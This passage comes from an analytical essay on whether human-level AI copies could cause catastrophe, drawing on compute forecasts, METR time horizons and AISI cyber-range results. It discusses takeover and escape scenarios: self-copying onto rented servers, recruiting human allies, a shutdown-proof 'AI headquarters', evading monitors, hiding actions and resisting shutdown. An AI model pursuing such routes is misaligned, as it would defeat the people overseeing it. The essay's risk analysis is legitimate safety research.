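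So Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies no longer seems outlandish, and companies could run that many without a training run of 10³⁰ operations. Earlier forecasts were similar in size. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, who expected there to be enough hardware to run 3 million copies of GPT-5 in parallel, and ten times as many of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected perhaps 100 million human equivalents soon after AGI.

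But Li and Bye's figures are projections, and many of the chips don't exist yet. Companies may take longer than expected to build data centres for them, or may find too few paying customers to keep the chips in use.

Counting operations can also mislead, because an agent on a long job has to keep a record of its work in the chip's memory. The number of agents a chip can run therefore depends on its memory size and how fast it moves data, as well as how fast it does arithmetic. Jason Li of Epoch AI, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. However, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), when Epoch AI checked its method on a real model, Kimi K3,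 one of Nvidia's newest systems delivered only about half of the predicted output.

More importantly, an agent isn't the same as a worker. In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reported that none of the six models tried on real tasks from Epoch's own work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A hundred million agents that each fall short of an ordinary employee might still do an enormous amount of useful or harmful work, but they aren't the population Karnofsky described.

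No single company controls all this hardware, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Karnofsky thinks hardware controlled by others could be dangerous too. A world with many powerful computers but only a few human-level systems would have what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system could break into some servers, copy itself, earn money and have human allies rent more machines. Because it would start from one copy, its success would depend on how well people secure their computers and how closely they watch who rents them.

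### What a large workforce can and can't speed up

Karnofsky suggests that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid professional, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. Together, he thinks, they could build a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. These professions set a higher standard than the ordinary skilled worker, and he also assumes that 300 million copies could all find profitable work. Trading profits are limited, for instance, and copies that all spotted the same opportunity would compete them away.

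Still, copies would have advantages over the same number of people. A company that wants 10,000 more security engineers has to find them or spend years training them, while a developer with one good model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, describes further advantages in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). New copies can start with everything an existing copy knows about a project, they can exchange code and experimental records without onboarding, and they presumably won't leave to found a rival company.

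Copies of a system share its weaknesses as well as its skills. Trammell points out that copies of today's models have much the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding a way into a secure network. If the attempts are independent, 300 copies have about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. But if every copy overlooks the same flaw for the same reason, 300 copies have little more chance than one. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make copies more varied than a human team, because a neural network is much easier to change than a brain.

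Adding workers also can't speed up some kinds of work. Suppose a project would take one worker 1,000 days, and 100 of those days go to steps that must be done one after another. If N workers divide the rest perfectly, the project takes 100 + 900/N days. Ten workers finish in 190 days and a hundred in 109, but a million still need just over 100. The speed of each copy can therefore matter even when there are plenty of copies, because faster thinking can also shorten the steps that must be done in order. But it can't shorten delays that don't come from thinking, such as a two-week wait for cells to grow.

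Trammell makes the same point with the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. Adding engineers won't make this possible in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements, probably several times. A good enough simulator would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that also covers methods for dividing work among many agents and combining the results. In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but that a sudden, large increase in automated researchers could reverse this.

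He still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly in many fields, and he thinks the switch from people to AI could itself bring a large one-off improvement in coordination. He objects to the assumption in standard economic models that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. He says researchers have barely studied where the limit lies, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when the extra agents start duplicating each other's work.

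A shortage of equipment could impose a limit too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI research that needs both researchers and computing. It uses a standard economic formula for how well one input can stand in for another:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing and L is the number of researchers, all set to 1 for today's level, with equal weight on the two inputs. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and when it is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve. With ρ = −0.2 and K fixed, the L term shrinks towards zero as researchers are added, and Y approaches (½)⁻⁵, or 32. So even unlimited researchers could speed up progress only about 30 times. That ceiling is still very high, since a decade of progress would take about four months, but it depends heavily on ρ and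 would be only 2 at ρ = −1.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a reason to doubt that the ceiling is very low. It describes a hypothetical AI company with the same total computing power as today's leaders but far fewer researchers, who also have much less time to think between experiments. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should, by the same reasoning, expect a large number of fast automated researchers to make much more. The essay acknowledges that the comparison may not hold in both directions. For example, a restaurant would struggle if it lost nine of its ten cooks, but hiring 90 more would add little because the kitchen would be too crowded.

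Software can spread almost instantly, but factories have to build each robot from physical components, as Epoch AI notes in *How fast could robot production scale up?*. If 300 million AI remote workers suddenly appeared, they would therefore depend on people, or on a much smaller number of robots, for physical work.

The number of copies matters much more for some harms than for others. Checking 100,000 companies' networks for a known weakness can be split into 100,000 separate jobs, and a single success can do a lot of damage. The same goes for fraud, where each victim is a separate job. Extra copies help less with developing a new weapon, which takes a series of physical tests, or with fighting a war, which takes factories, fuel and transport. A large population of copies therefore makes serious damage much more plausible than the defeat of humanity, which would also require this slower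 physical work.

### Putting the scenario in an actual 2036

Karnofsky's example includes a developer and several hundred million copies of its new system, but mostly leaves out governments. A realistic version set in 2036 would have to include them. If the United States and China were both close to human-level AI, each might see the other's lead as a threat to its survival. The trailing country would have strong reasons to steal the model, block chip supplies or sabotage data centres. The leader might keep its monopoly for only six months to two years.

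A government in that position might not let its copies spend time on general scientific research, which produces results slowly and unpredictably. It could get quicker results by using them for weapons, surveillance or control of raw materials. In that case, several hundred million copies might never work together on one developer's projects, or have the chance to build up the wealth Karnofsky imagines.

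A company that suddenly put a million copies to work on research would have to decide what each should do, who should check it and in what order it had to happen. This is hard even for a thousand office workers who depend on each other's results, although it is fairly easy for a million drones that watch a city. New products also need prototypes, trials and approval from regulators, while competitors lobby against them. The copies might produce many designs in their first year but very little income. These delays would slow how quickly copies could earn the money to pay for more copies, but they needn't stop the growth. Investors might lend against promising designs, and companies that had used weaker AI for years might know how to organise the work.

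International rivalry could also make a takeover easier. Karnofsky thinks AI systems that turned against people would need somewhere safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters", and suggests they might get human allies to set one up. Governments afraid of sabotage might build such places themselves, with armed guards, their own power supply and a staff used to secrecy. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a site was protecting the AI from foreign spies or from its own overseers. The country that was behind in AI development would also have the least time to check that its system was safe.

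None of this requires 300 million copies. A few hundred thousand copies running a country's drones and intelligence analysis might be more dangerous than a much larger number answering customers' questions, because they would have more authority.

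## What do tools, autonomy and persistence add to problem-solving skill?

A model can explain how to move money between bank accounts, but no money moves unless someone follows the explanation or connects the model to an account. The same model can therefore be nearly harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, even though its answers are equally good in both.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, build on this point. They argue that when an AI system acts on its own, the danger depends on a combination of capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, which is the ability to predict how others will react and adapt to it. They write the combination as:

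Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

Here Π is the system's potential to cause serious effects by itself, and the letters in brackets stand for the five properties in that order. Because g has no stated form, nobody can calculate with it or prove it wrong, so it works better as a checklist. Sienicki and Sienicki reject simply multiplying the properties, which would make any system without autonomy look harmless even though it can still help a criminal. A single action can also do lasting damage without persistence.

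Even a high Π wouldn't mean that harm was likely. The system would also have to do something its developers didn't intend, and the safeguards around it would have to fail.

### What each property contributes

Tools give a system access to the world. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that OpenAI's GPT-4 could only produce output for people to read, but developers quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and use other software. An agent built this way chooses a step, takes it, looks at the result and chooses again. What it can do depends heavily on its permissions. If it can read a database but not write to it, it can't alter the records directly, however clever it is, though it might persuade a person to alter them.

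Autonomy lets a system act without a human approving each step. If a task takes 1,000 actions and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the review takes nearly 17 hours. A company in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to skip the review or approve everything without looking. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much freedom operators give a system from how reliably the system uses it. Operators can give broad permissions to a system that is bad at long tasks, and its mistakes then take effect before anyone reviews them.

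Persistence lets an agent try again and build on what it has learned. A memory file and a program that restarts the agent every morning would be enough, even if the agent had no wish to survive.

Running many copies of an AI system allows many attempts at once, but it doesn't replace persistence. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 workers could divide them up. Repairing a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem, is a long task in METR's sense, and extra copies help with it much less.

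Together, tools, autonomy and persistence make it easier to see how a system of ordinary skill could do serious damage. Sienicki and Sienicki, like Sotala, reject the idea that only superintelligence is dangerous, and they stress access and widespread dependence on AI as well as particular abilities. But they say this doesn't show that current or moderately capable systems could cause an existential outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Anyone claiming that would need to give a credible path to one of those outcomes and explain why safeguards, survivors and attempts at recovery would all fail to prevent it.

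### Small error rates and second chances

In early 2025, AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This may be partly because each added step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The last column of this table shows what happens if the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once.

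| Success at each step | 32-step task | 100-step task | 32-step task with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 0.6% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 37% | 99.7% |

One retry per step helps more than raising reliability from 95% to 99%, but the agent has to notice its mistakes and be able to reverse them. With one retry per step, an agent that is right 95% of the time and notices only half of its failures finishes the 32 steps about 43% of the time.

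An agent can also repeat the whole task. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. An attacking system that usually fails could therefore still be almost certain to break in eventually.

Persistence helps less if a failed attempt can get the agent caught. Suppose the defenders detect half of all failures, and detection ends the effort. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of getting caught and a 35% chance of failing unnoticed, in which case the agent tries again. The overall chance of success falls to 30/65, or about 46%, and attempts beyond the tenth hardly raise it. If the defenders detect only one failure in ten, the agent succeeds about 80% of the time within ten attempts. If they detect nine in ten, it succeeds about 32% of the time, barely more than with a single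 attempt. Good monitoring can therefore remove most of the advantage of persistence without making the system less skilled.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. METR tested an agent running GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten attempts at each task would therefore solve only about two thirds of them, whereas independent attempts with the same average success rate, about 50%, would solve 99.9%. Repeating an attempt doesn't help when the system lacks a necessary ability, and neither does running extra copies with the same weakness.

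Dependence between attempts can also help the agent. If it keeps notes, it may do better on its fifth attempt than on its first. But defenders learn too, and may fix the weakness it was about to exploit.

Some harmful plans need more reliability than others. An attacker willing to break into any one of a hundred companies can use a system that fails most of the time. A secret bid for power can't tolerate as much failure, because even a 1% risk of exposure each week would leave it only about a 7% chance of staying secret for five years. Unreliable systems are therefore much better suited to causing serious damage than to taking control of a society.

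### How long a task can AI systems finish?

METR uses time horizons to measure how long a task AI agents can complete. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a human expert. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's estimated chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

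These horizons measure task difficulty, not how long a system can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

*tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, reports that METR's first measurement of GPT-5 in 2025 found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025). If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, a system with that 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. GPT-5 failed more short tasks than a constant risk would predict, which fits the finding that it failed some tasks on every attempt, regardless of their length.

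METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. That leaves a gap in the evidence on plans that would fail after a single mistake.

Horizons have grown quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, estimates that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using METR's later results, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or grown about sevenfold a year. AISI's own tests of hacking skill, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave a similar doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two models it tested did better than that trend predicted.

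By May 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. That month METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A system's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so testers need enough tasks that the system fails to estimate it. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The horizon of a system that passes the longest tasks in a test could be slightly longer than those tasks or much longer.

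The exact values were uncertain even before that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

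METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to test. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

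Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the usual time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tasks a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. He relies partly on data from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Those rates are low for systems that supposedly have horizons of many hours. METR accepts much of this criticism. It says its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project.

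OpenAI's figures still aren't very reassuring. The success rate on the longer tasks had been only 13% in March, and a system that succeeds 35% of the time can be dangerous if its user can try several times. The kind of task matters too. Breaking into a computer network resembles METR's tests in that the attacker usually finds out quickly whether a step has worked. A campaign to win political influence gives much slower and vaguer feedback, so good results on software tasks are weaker evidence that AI could run one.

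### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests whether models can carry out long cyberattacks on simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

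A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate for the whole attack would mean about 96.3% reliability at each step, and a 60% rate would mean about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate. Ten attempts are too few to measure either rate precisely, but the calculation shows why a system can seem to go quite suddenly from failing at long tasks to completing them. The later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed this range, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

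The models also did better when they worked for longer. AISI let them process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and they were still making progress when they reached that limit.

These were easy targets, though. The networks were small and badly defended, and the models started with access to them. Nobody was watching for intruders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore measured the case from the earlier arithmetic in which a failed attempt carries no penalty. It said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

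AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ten such runs would cost less than a few days of a security specialist's time.

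The new range addresses some of the doubts about the old one, but it lacks the defence that matters most for persistence, a security team, human or AI, that investigates and responds. Its machines had automatic protection, but AISI had turned off one of the network's security features, along with the models' safeguards against hacking. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

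But many real organisations don't have a capable security team. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own. He also expected openly available models to have similar abilities during 2027.

Zero Energy may not be good evidence about human-level AI. The successful models developed new techniques during the attack and did better than the people who built the range expected, so they may be much more skilled at this work than an ordinary security professional. The Last Ones is better evidence about ordinary skill, because a human expert could do the same work in a few days. Together, the tests are strong evidence that AI agents can seriously damage poorly defended organisations. They give much less reason to expect a global catastrophe, which would probably require many successful attacks whose effects spread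 faster than people could repair them.

### If people try to switch it off

An AI system normally persists only as long as somebody keeps it running. An agent that could copy itself to other computers might carry on after its operators shut it down. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future AI systems might spread across the world's servers as computer worms do. They want outside auditors to have enough access to check models for this ability.

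For self-replication of this kind, the agent would have to get its own model files out of the developer's systems, find hardware that could run them, pay for that hardware or hide its use, and keep the new copy working. If it had a 70% chance at each of these four difficult jobs, it would manage all of them only about 24% of the time. A worm has an easier task because it is a small program that can run on ordinary computers. The most capable AI models need expensive specialised chips, whose owners may well notice someone else using them. Success on a simulated network is evidence that an agent can break in, but only weak evidence that it could keep itself running for months while people looked for it.

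An AI system may be hard to switch off even if it has not escaped. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way to provide essential services without it. If a hospital relied on an AI system to schedule operations and order drugs, its managers might leave the system running for days after finding a serious fault.

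## If skilled people have not destroyed civilisation, why would equally skilled AI systems?

The world already has billions of human-level minds, some of them cruel, fanatical or desperate. If only one working-age adult in a thousand wanted to do society serious harm, that would be about 5 million people who could use tools, work unsupervised and stick to a plan for years. Civilisation has survived, so ordinary skill and bad intentions evidently aren't enough to destroy it. Anyone who expects human-level AI to do so has to explain what would be different.

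This objection is weaker for disasters smaller than the destruction of civilisation. Each of the two world wars killed more than ten million people, Sotala's threshold for a global catastrophe. The wars required governments that could make millions of people work together, but not superhuman intelligence. Numbers and organisation seem to matter more than individual brilliance, and copies of an AI system might provide both.

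The historical record is also short. People have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. If they had run a 1% risk of destroying civilisation every year, civilisation would still have had a 45% chance of surviving all 80.

Karnofsky accepts much of the objection. In his Cold Takes post, he calls civilisation "pretty robust" and notes that it came through the world wars without seeming to get very close to collapse. He worries about AI systems that have the same basic abilities as people and could also outnumber them, which he calculates might happen through copying. Whether greater numbers would be enough to destroy civilisation depends on what currently holds malicious people back, and on whether it would also hold back AI copies.

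### What restrains a person

Most people won't help to kill strangers, and some will report anyone who asks them to. Suppose 100 people know about a plot and each has a 2% chance of going to the police. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them does. Copies of a model all went through the same training, so they might all make the same choice, and the chance of a report would then be only 2%. But if training made the model refuse to take part, every copy would refuse, which no government can expect of its citizens. In practice, copies with different instructions and histories don't always behave alike, so the real case probably lies between independent decisions and identical ones.

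Fear of punishment also works differently for AI systems. A person who is caught may spend years in prison. A copy of an AI system that pursues a goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, but it loses little if other copies carry on with the same goal. However, developers can retrain or withdraw an entire model because of what one copy did, while courts can't imprison people just for being similar to a criminal. Deterrence may therefore be weak against a single copy but strong against the model as a whole, as long as the developer finds out what the copy did.

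Recruiting is slow and risky for human conspirators. They have to find people, test their loyalty and often pay them, and any recruit might give them away. A new copy of an AI system needs no persuasion if it already shares the plotters' goal, but it needs hardware to run on. Existing copies usually have other work to do. A million copies might each be assisting a different customer, with separate instructions and no way to contact one another. A copy that wanted accomplices would have to get control of more computers, or reach other copies through channels that their operators can monitor.

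Even dictators depend on soldiers, farmers and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. Copies of an AI system could replace many of the office workers that a large plot would need, but not the electricians or lorry drivers. Of all the restraints on people, this dependence on others probably applies most fully to AI, at least until robots can do most physical work.

### Would copies agree with each other?

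Human conspirators fall out over aims, money and who is in charge. Copies of an AI system could also come into conflict, because the same training doesn't guarantee compatible goals. If each copy tries to get the highest score on its own task, two copies that need the same chip are rivals. Copies have a natural reason to cooperate only if they are all trying to bring about the same result in the world.

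*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested whether models cooperate more when they believe they are dealing with themselves. The models played a public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions in five or six of the nine combinations of instructions. All but one of the models then contributed less when instructed to put the group first, and more when instructed to be selfish. When four copies of each model played together, being told this raised the contributions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 under every set of instructions, but had no clear effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

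Groups of agents can also struggle to agree when they have nothing to argue about. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups to settle on a number when no agent cared which number it was. The groups couldn't do this reliably, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions rather than agreement on a bad answer. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) compares agents with a classical mathematical result, which shows that a group can always reach agreement in principle if

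N ≥ 3B + 1

where N is the number of members and B is the number who misbehave. A group of 100 could therefore cope with 33 saboteurs. Groups of AI agents failed well within this limit. Conflicting preferences cause trouble as well. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), players had to agree on a colour although they preferred different ones, and most openly available models managed it less often than people do.

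These failures aren't very reassuring, because an agent that can write software could run an ordinary program that implements the classical solution instead of reaching agreement by discussion. Some newer models also coordinate readily without being told to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared place to store notes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used it to coordinate in all 50 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 2 of 50 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. The difference depended mainly on whether agents wrote any notes. Greater capability doesn't explain it, since OpenAI's smallest model coordinated in 45 of 49 trials. A new version of a model could easily start writing notes, so the fact that current versions rarely do is a poor safeguard. What agents have done together outside experiments is better evidence than any of these games.

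### Would copies make the same mistakes?

Even people working separately tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by 23 AI models and also found many shared failures.

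Different AI models can share weaknesses, as copies of one model do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. This may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

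*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, but these figures probably exaggerate how much the models share mistaken beliefs. The paper measures each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. So two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors (a correlation of 1) without sharing any mistaken belief.

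Shared mistakes can make copies easier to catch. Police learn only a little about the next burglar from arresting one, but a developer who finds a copy hiding what it has done can put other copies in the same situation thousands of times and find out what triggers the behaviour. If the copies all hide their actions in the same way, a single detection rule might catch them all.

However, shared mistakes also weaken oversight when a model oversees copies of itself. A company might use one model to write its software, test it and watch for intruders, and all three copies might overlook the same flaw. An attacker with a different model might find it. Using another company's model as the overseer may help, but the evidence on shared wrong answers suggests it won't always help much. The company would have to check whether the two models make different mistakes.

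### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep AI under control even if its capabilities keep increasing indefinitely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the concern should be power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today barely differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but technology has made them far more powerful.

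On this view, AI becomes dangerous in two steps. Capable systems gain power, and then people lose control of them. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is inevitable, so they try to make sure powerful systems will have acceptable goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step. They would give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor and audit it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that reviewers would approve actions without properly checking them, or that the company would lose out to a less careful competitor.

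This approach suits human-level AI well. A bank limits how much each cashier can take and counts the money at the end of the day, so its managers don't need to be cleverer than the cashiers or sure of their honesty. Controls like these would be less reliable against a system that could outthink everyone who designed them.

But companies have to use the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the pressure to do so to come from the market, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips when its owner sent it to buy some would never get a more important job. They also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was more cautious than Cruise and Uber and did better. They admit that social media went differently, partly because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a harm than that a car caused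 a crash. Much of the damage AI agents could do in office work may be similarly hard to trace.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that systems must earn trust gradually has another weakness, which is that an untrustworthy system might earn trust too. An embezzler may behave perfectly for years before getting access to the accounts, and an AI system might do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine the inside of a model, while an employer can't examine an accountant's mind. How much that helps depends on how well developers understand what they find. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

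Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large gap because armed forces are the organisations most able to give an ordinary AI system the means to kill millions of people.

### Would people see the danger coming?

If AI gains power only when people give it power, people should have many chances to stop giving it more. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) make this case in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They point out that AI can't maintain itself and depends on people to mine metals, make chips, build power stations and lay cables. A superintelligence would presumably realise this and try to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. To do without people, it would need a fully automated economy, and people could intervene at every major step towards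 one. Richards and colleagues see the building of autonomous weapons of mass destruction as another point at which people could intervene.

The argument is about extinction and is much weaker for smaller harms. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could accidentally kill millions, for example if a government built it into an autonomous nuclear strike system, and they think flawed AI is more likely to do this than superintelligent AI. An AI's dependence on people wouldn't prevent this, because power stations could keep running after ten million deaths, and a malfunctioning system might not account for its need for people.

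In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the checkpoints argument, which holds that people can prevent a catastrophe because a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and people could intervene at any of them. They doubt that checkpoints would help once a superintelligence existed, because it could hack into weapons systems, manipulate people, and make backups of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. The better opportunity is not to build it, but developers might not recognise a dangerous system in advance or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

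Later checkpoints look much more useful against human-level AI, because the case against them depends on abilities that such a system wouldn't have. But people may be even less likely to recognise the danger early, since human-level systems look less alarming. The failed pause is only weak evidence about the future, because companies might react very differently after a serious accident. Still, the argument's conclusion is only that people could intervene, and people often fail to stop preventable disasters.

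### Shutdown and rival AI systems

A hostile population of AI systems would be more vulnerable than a hostile population of people in one respect, because people can switch off the computers it runs on. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made this point in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and then turn it off. Large data centres are also hard to hide and easy to disconnect.

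Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for AI systems but doesn't find it very comforting. To shut a system down, people have to notice that something is wrong, know which computers to turn off, have the authority to do it and accept the consequences. They could fail at any of these steps. The systems might appear to be doing their normal work, or their computers might officially belong to a human ally. They might also become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack them, just as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today. All of this is much more plausible if the systems can keep a secret for years, and copies of ordinary ability would find that difficult.

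He expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together. AI systems might mostly behave well while their numbers grew, and a few scattered incidents might not persuade the world to stop using them. The comparison isn't exact, because rebels can meet in private, whereas AI copies would have to communicate through computers that other people own. The owners could record the messages, though somebody would still have to read them.

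Another common hope is that rival AI systems would keep each other in check, much as rival countries do. Karnofsky thinks this wouldn't help if the systems all had goals that differed from people's and were willing to coordinate against people. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with people.

AI systems with unintended goals might not work together, because their goals may be completely different. If one needs more computers to prove theorems and another needs them to trade shares, they are rivals, and each could gain by exposing the other. They might make a deal against people instead, but people can also offer deals, and at present people own nearly everything the systems might need. The balance of power is therefore a reasonable defence against one company's misaligned model, but not if most of the world's agents are copies of that model,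 or if similar training has given rival models the same dangerous goal.

Rivals might also fail to notice a gradual takeover like the one Sotala describes. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* includes a similar scenario, in which rivals never face an obvious attack to respond to.

### When defenders have the same AI

Malicious people also face defenders who are as skilled as they are, and those defenders will have AI too. If both sides had the same model, neither would gain an advantage from the model itself, so the outcome would depend on what each side could do with it and how soon.

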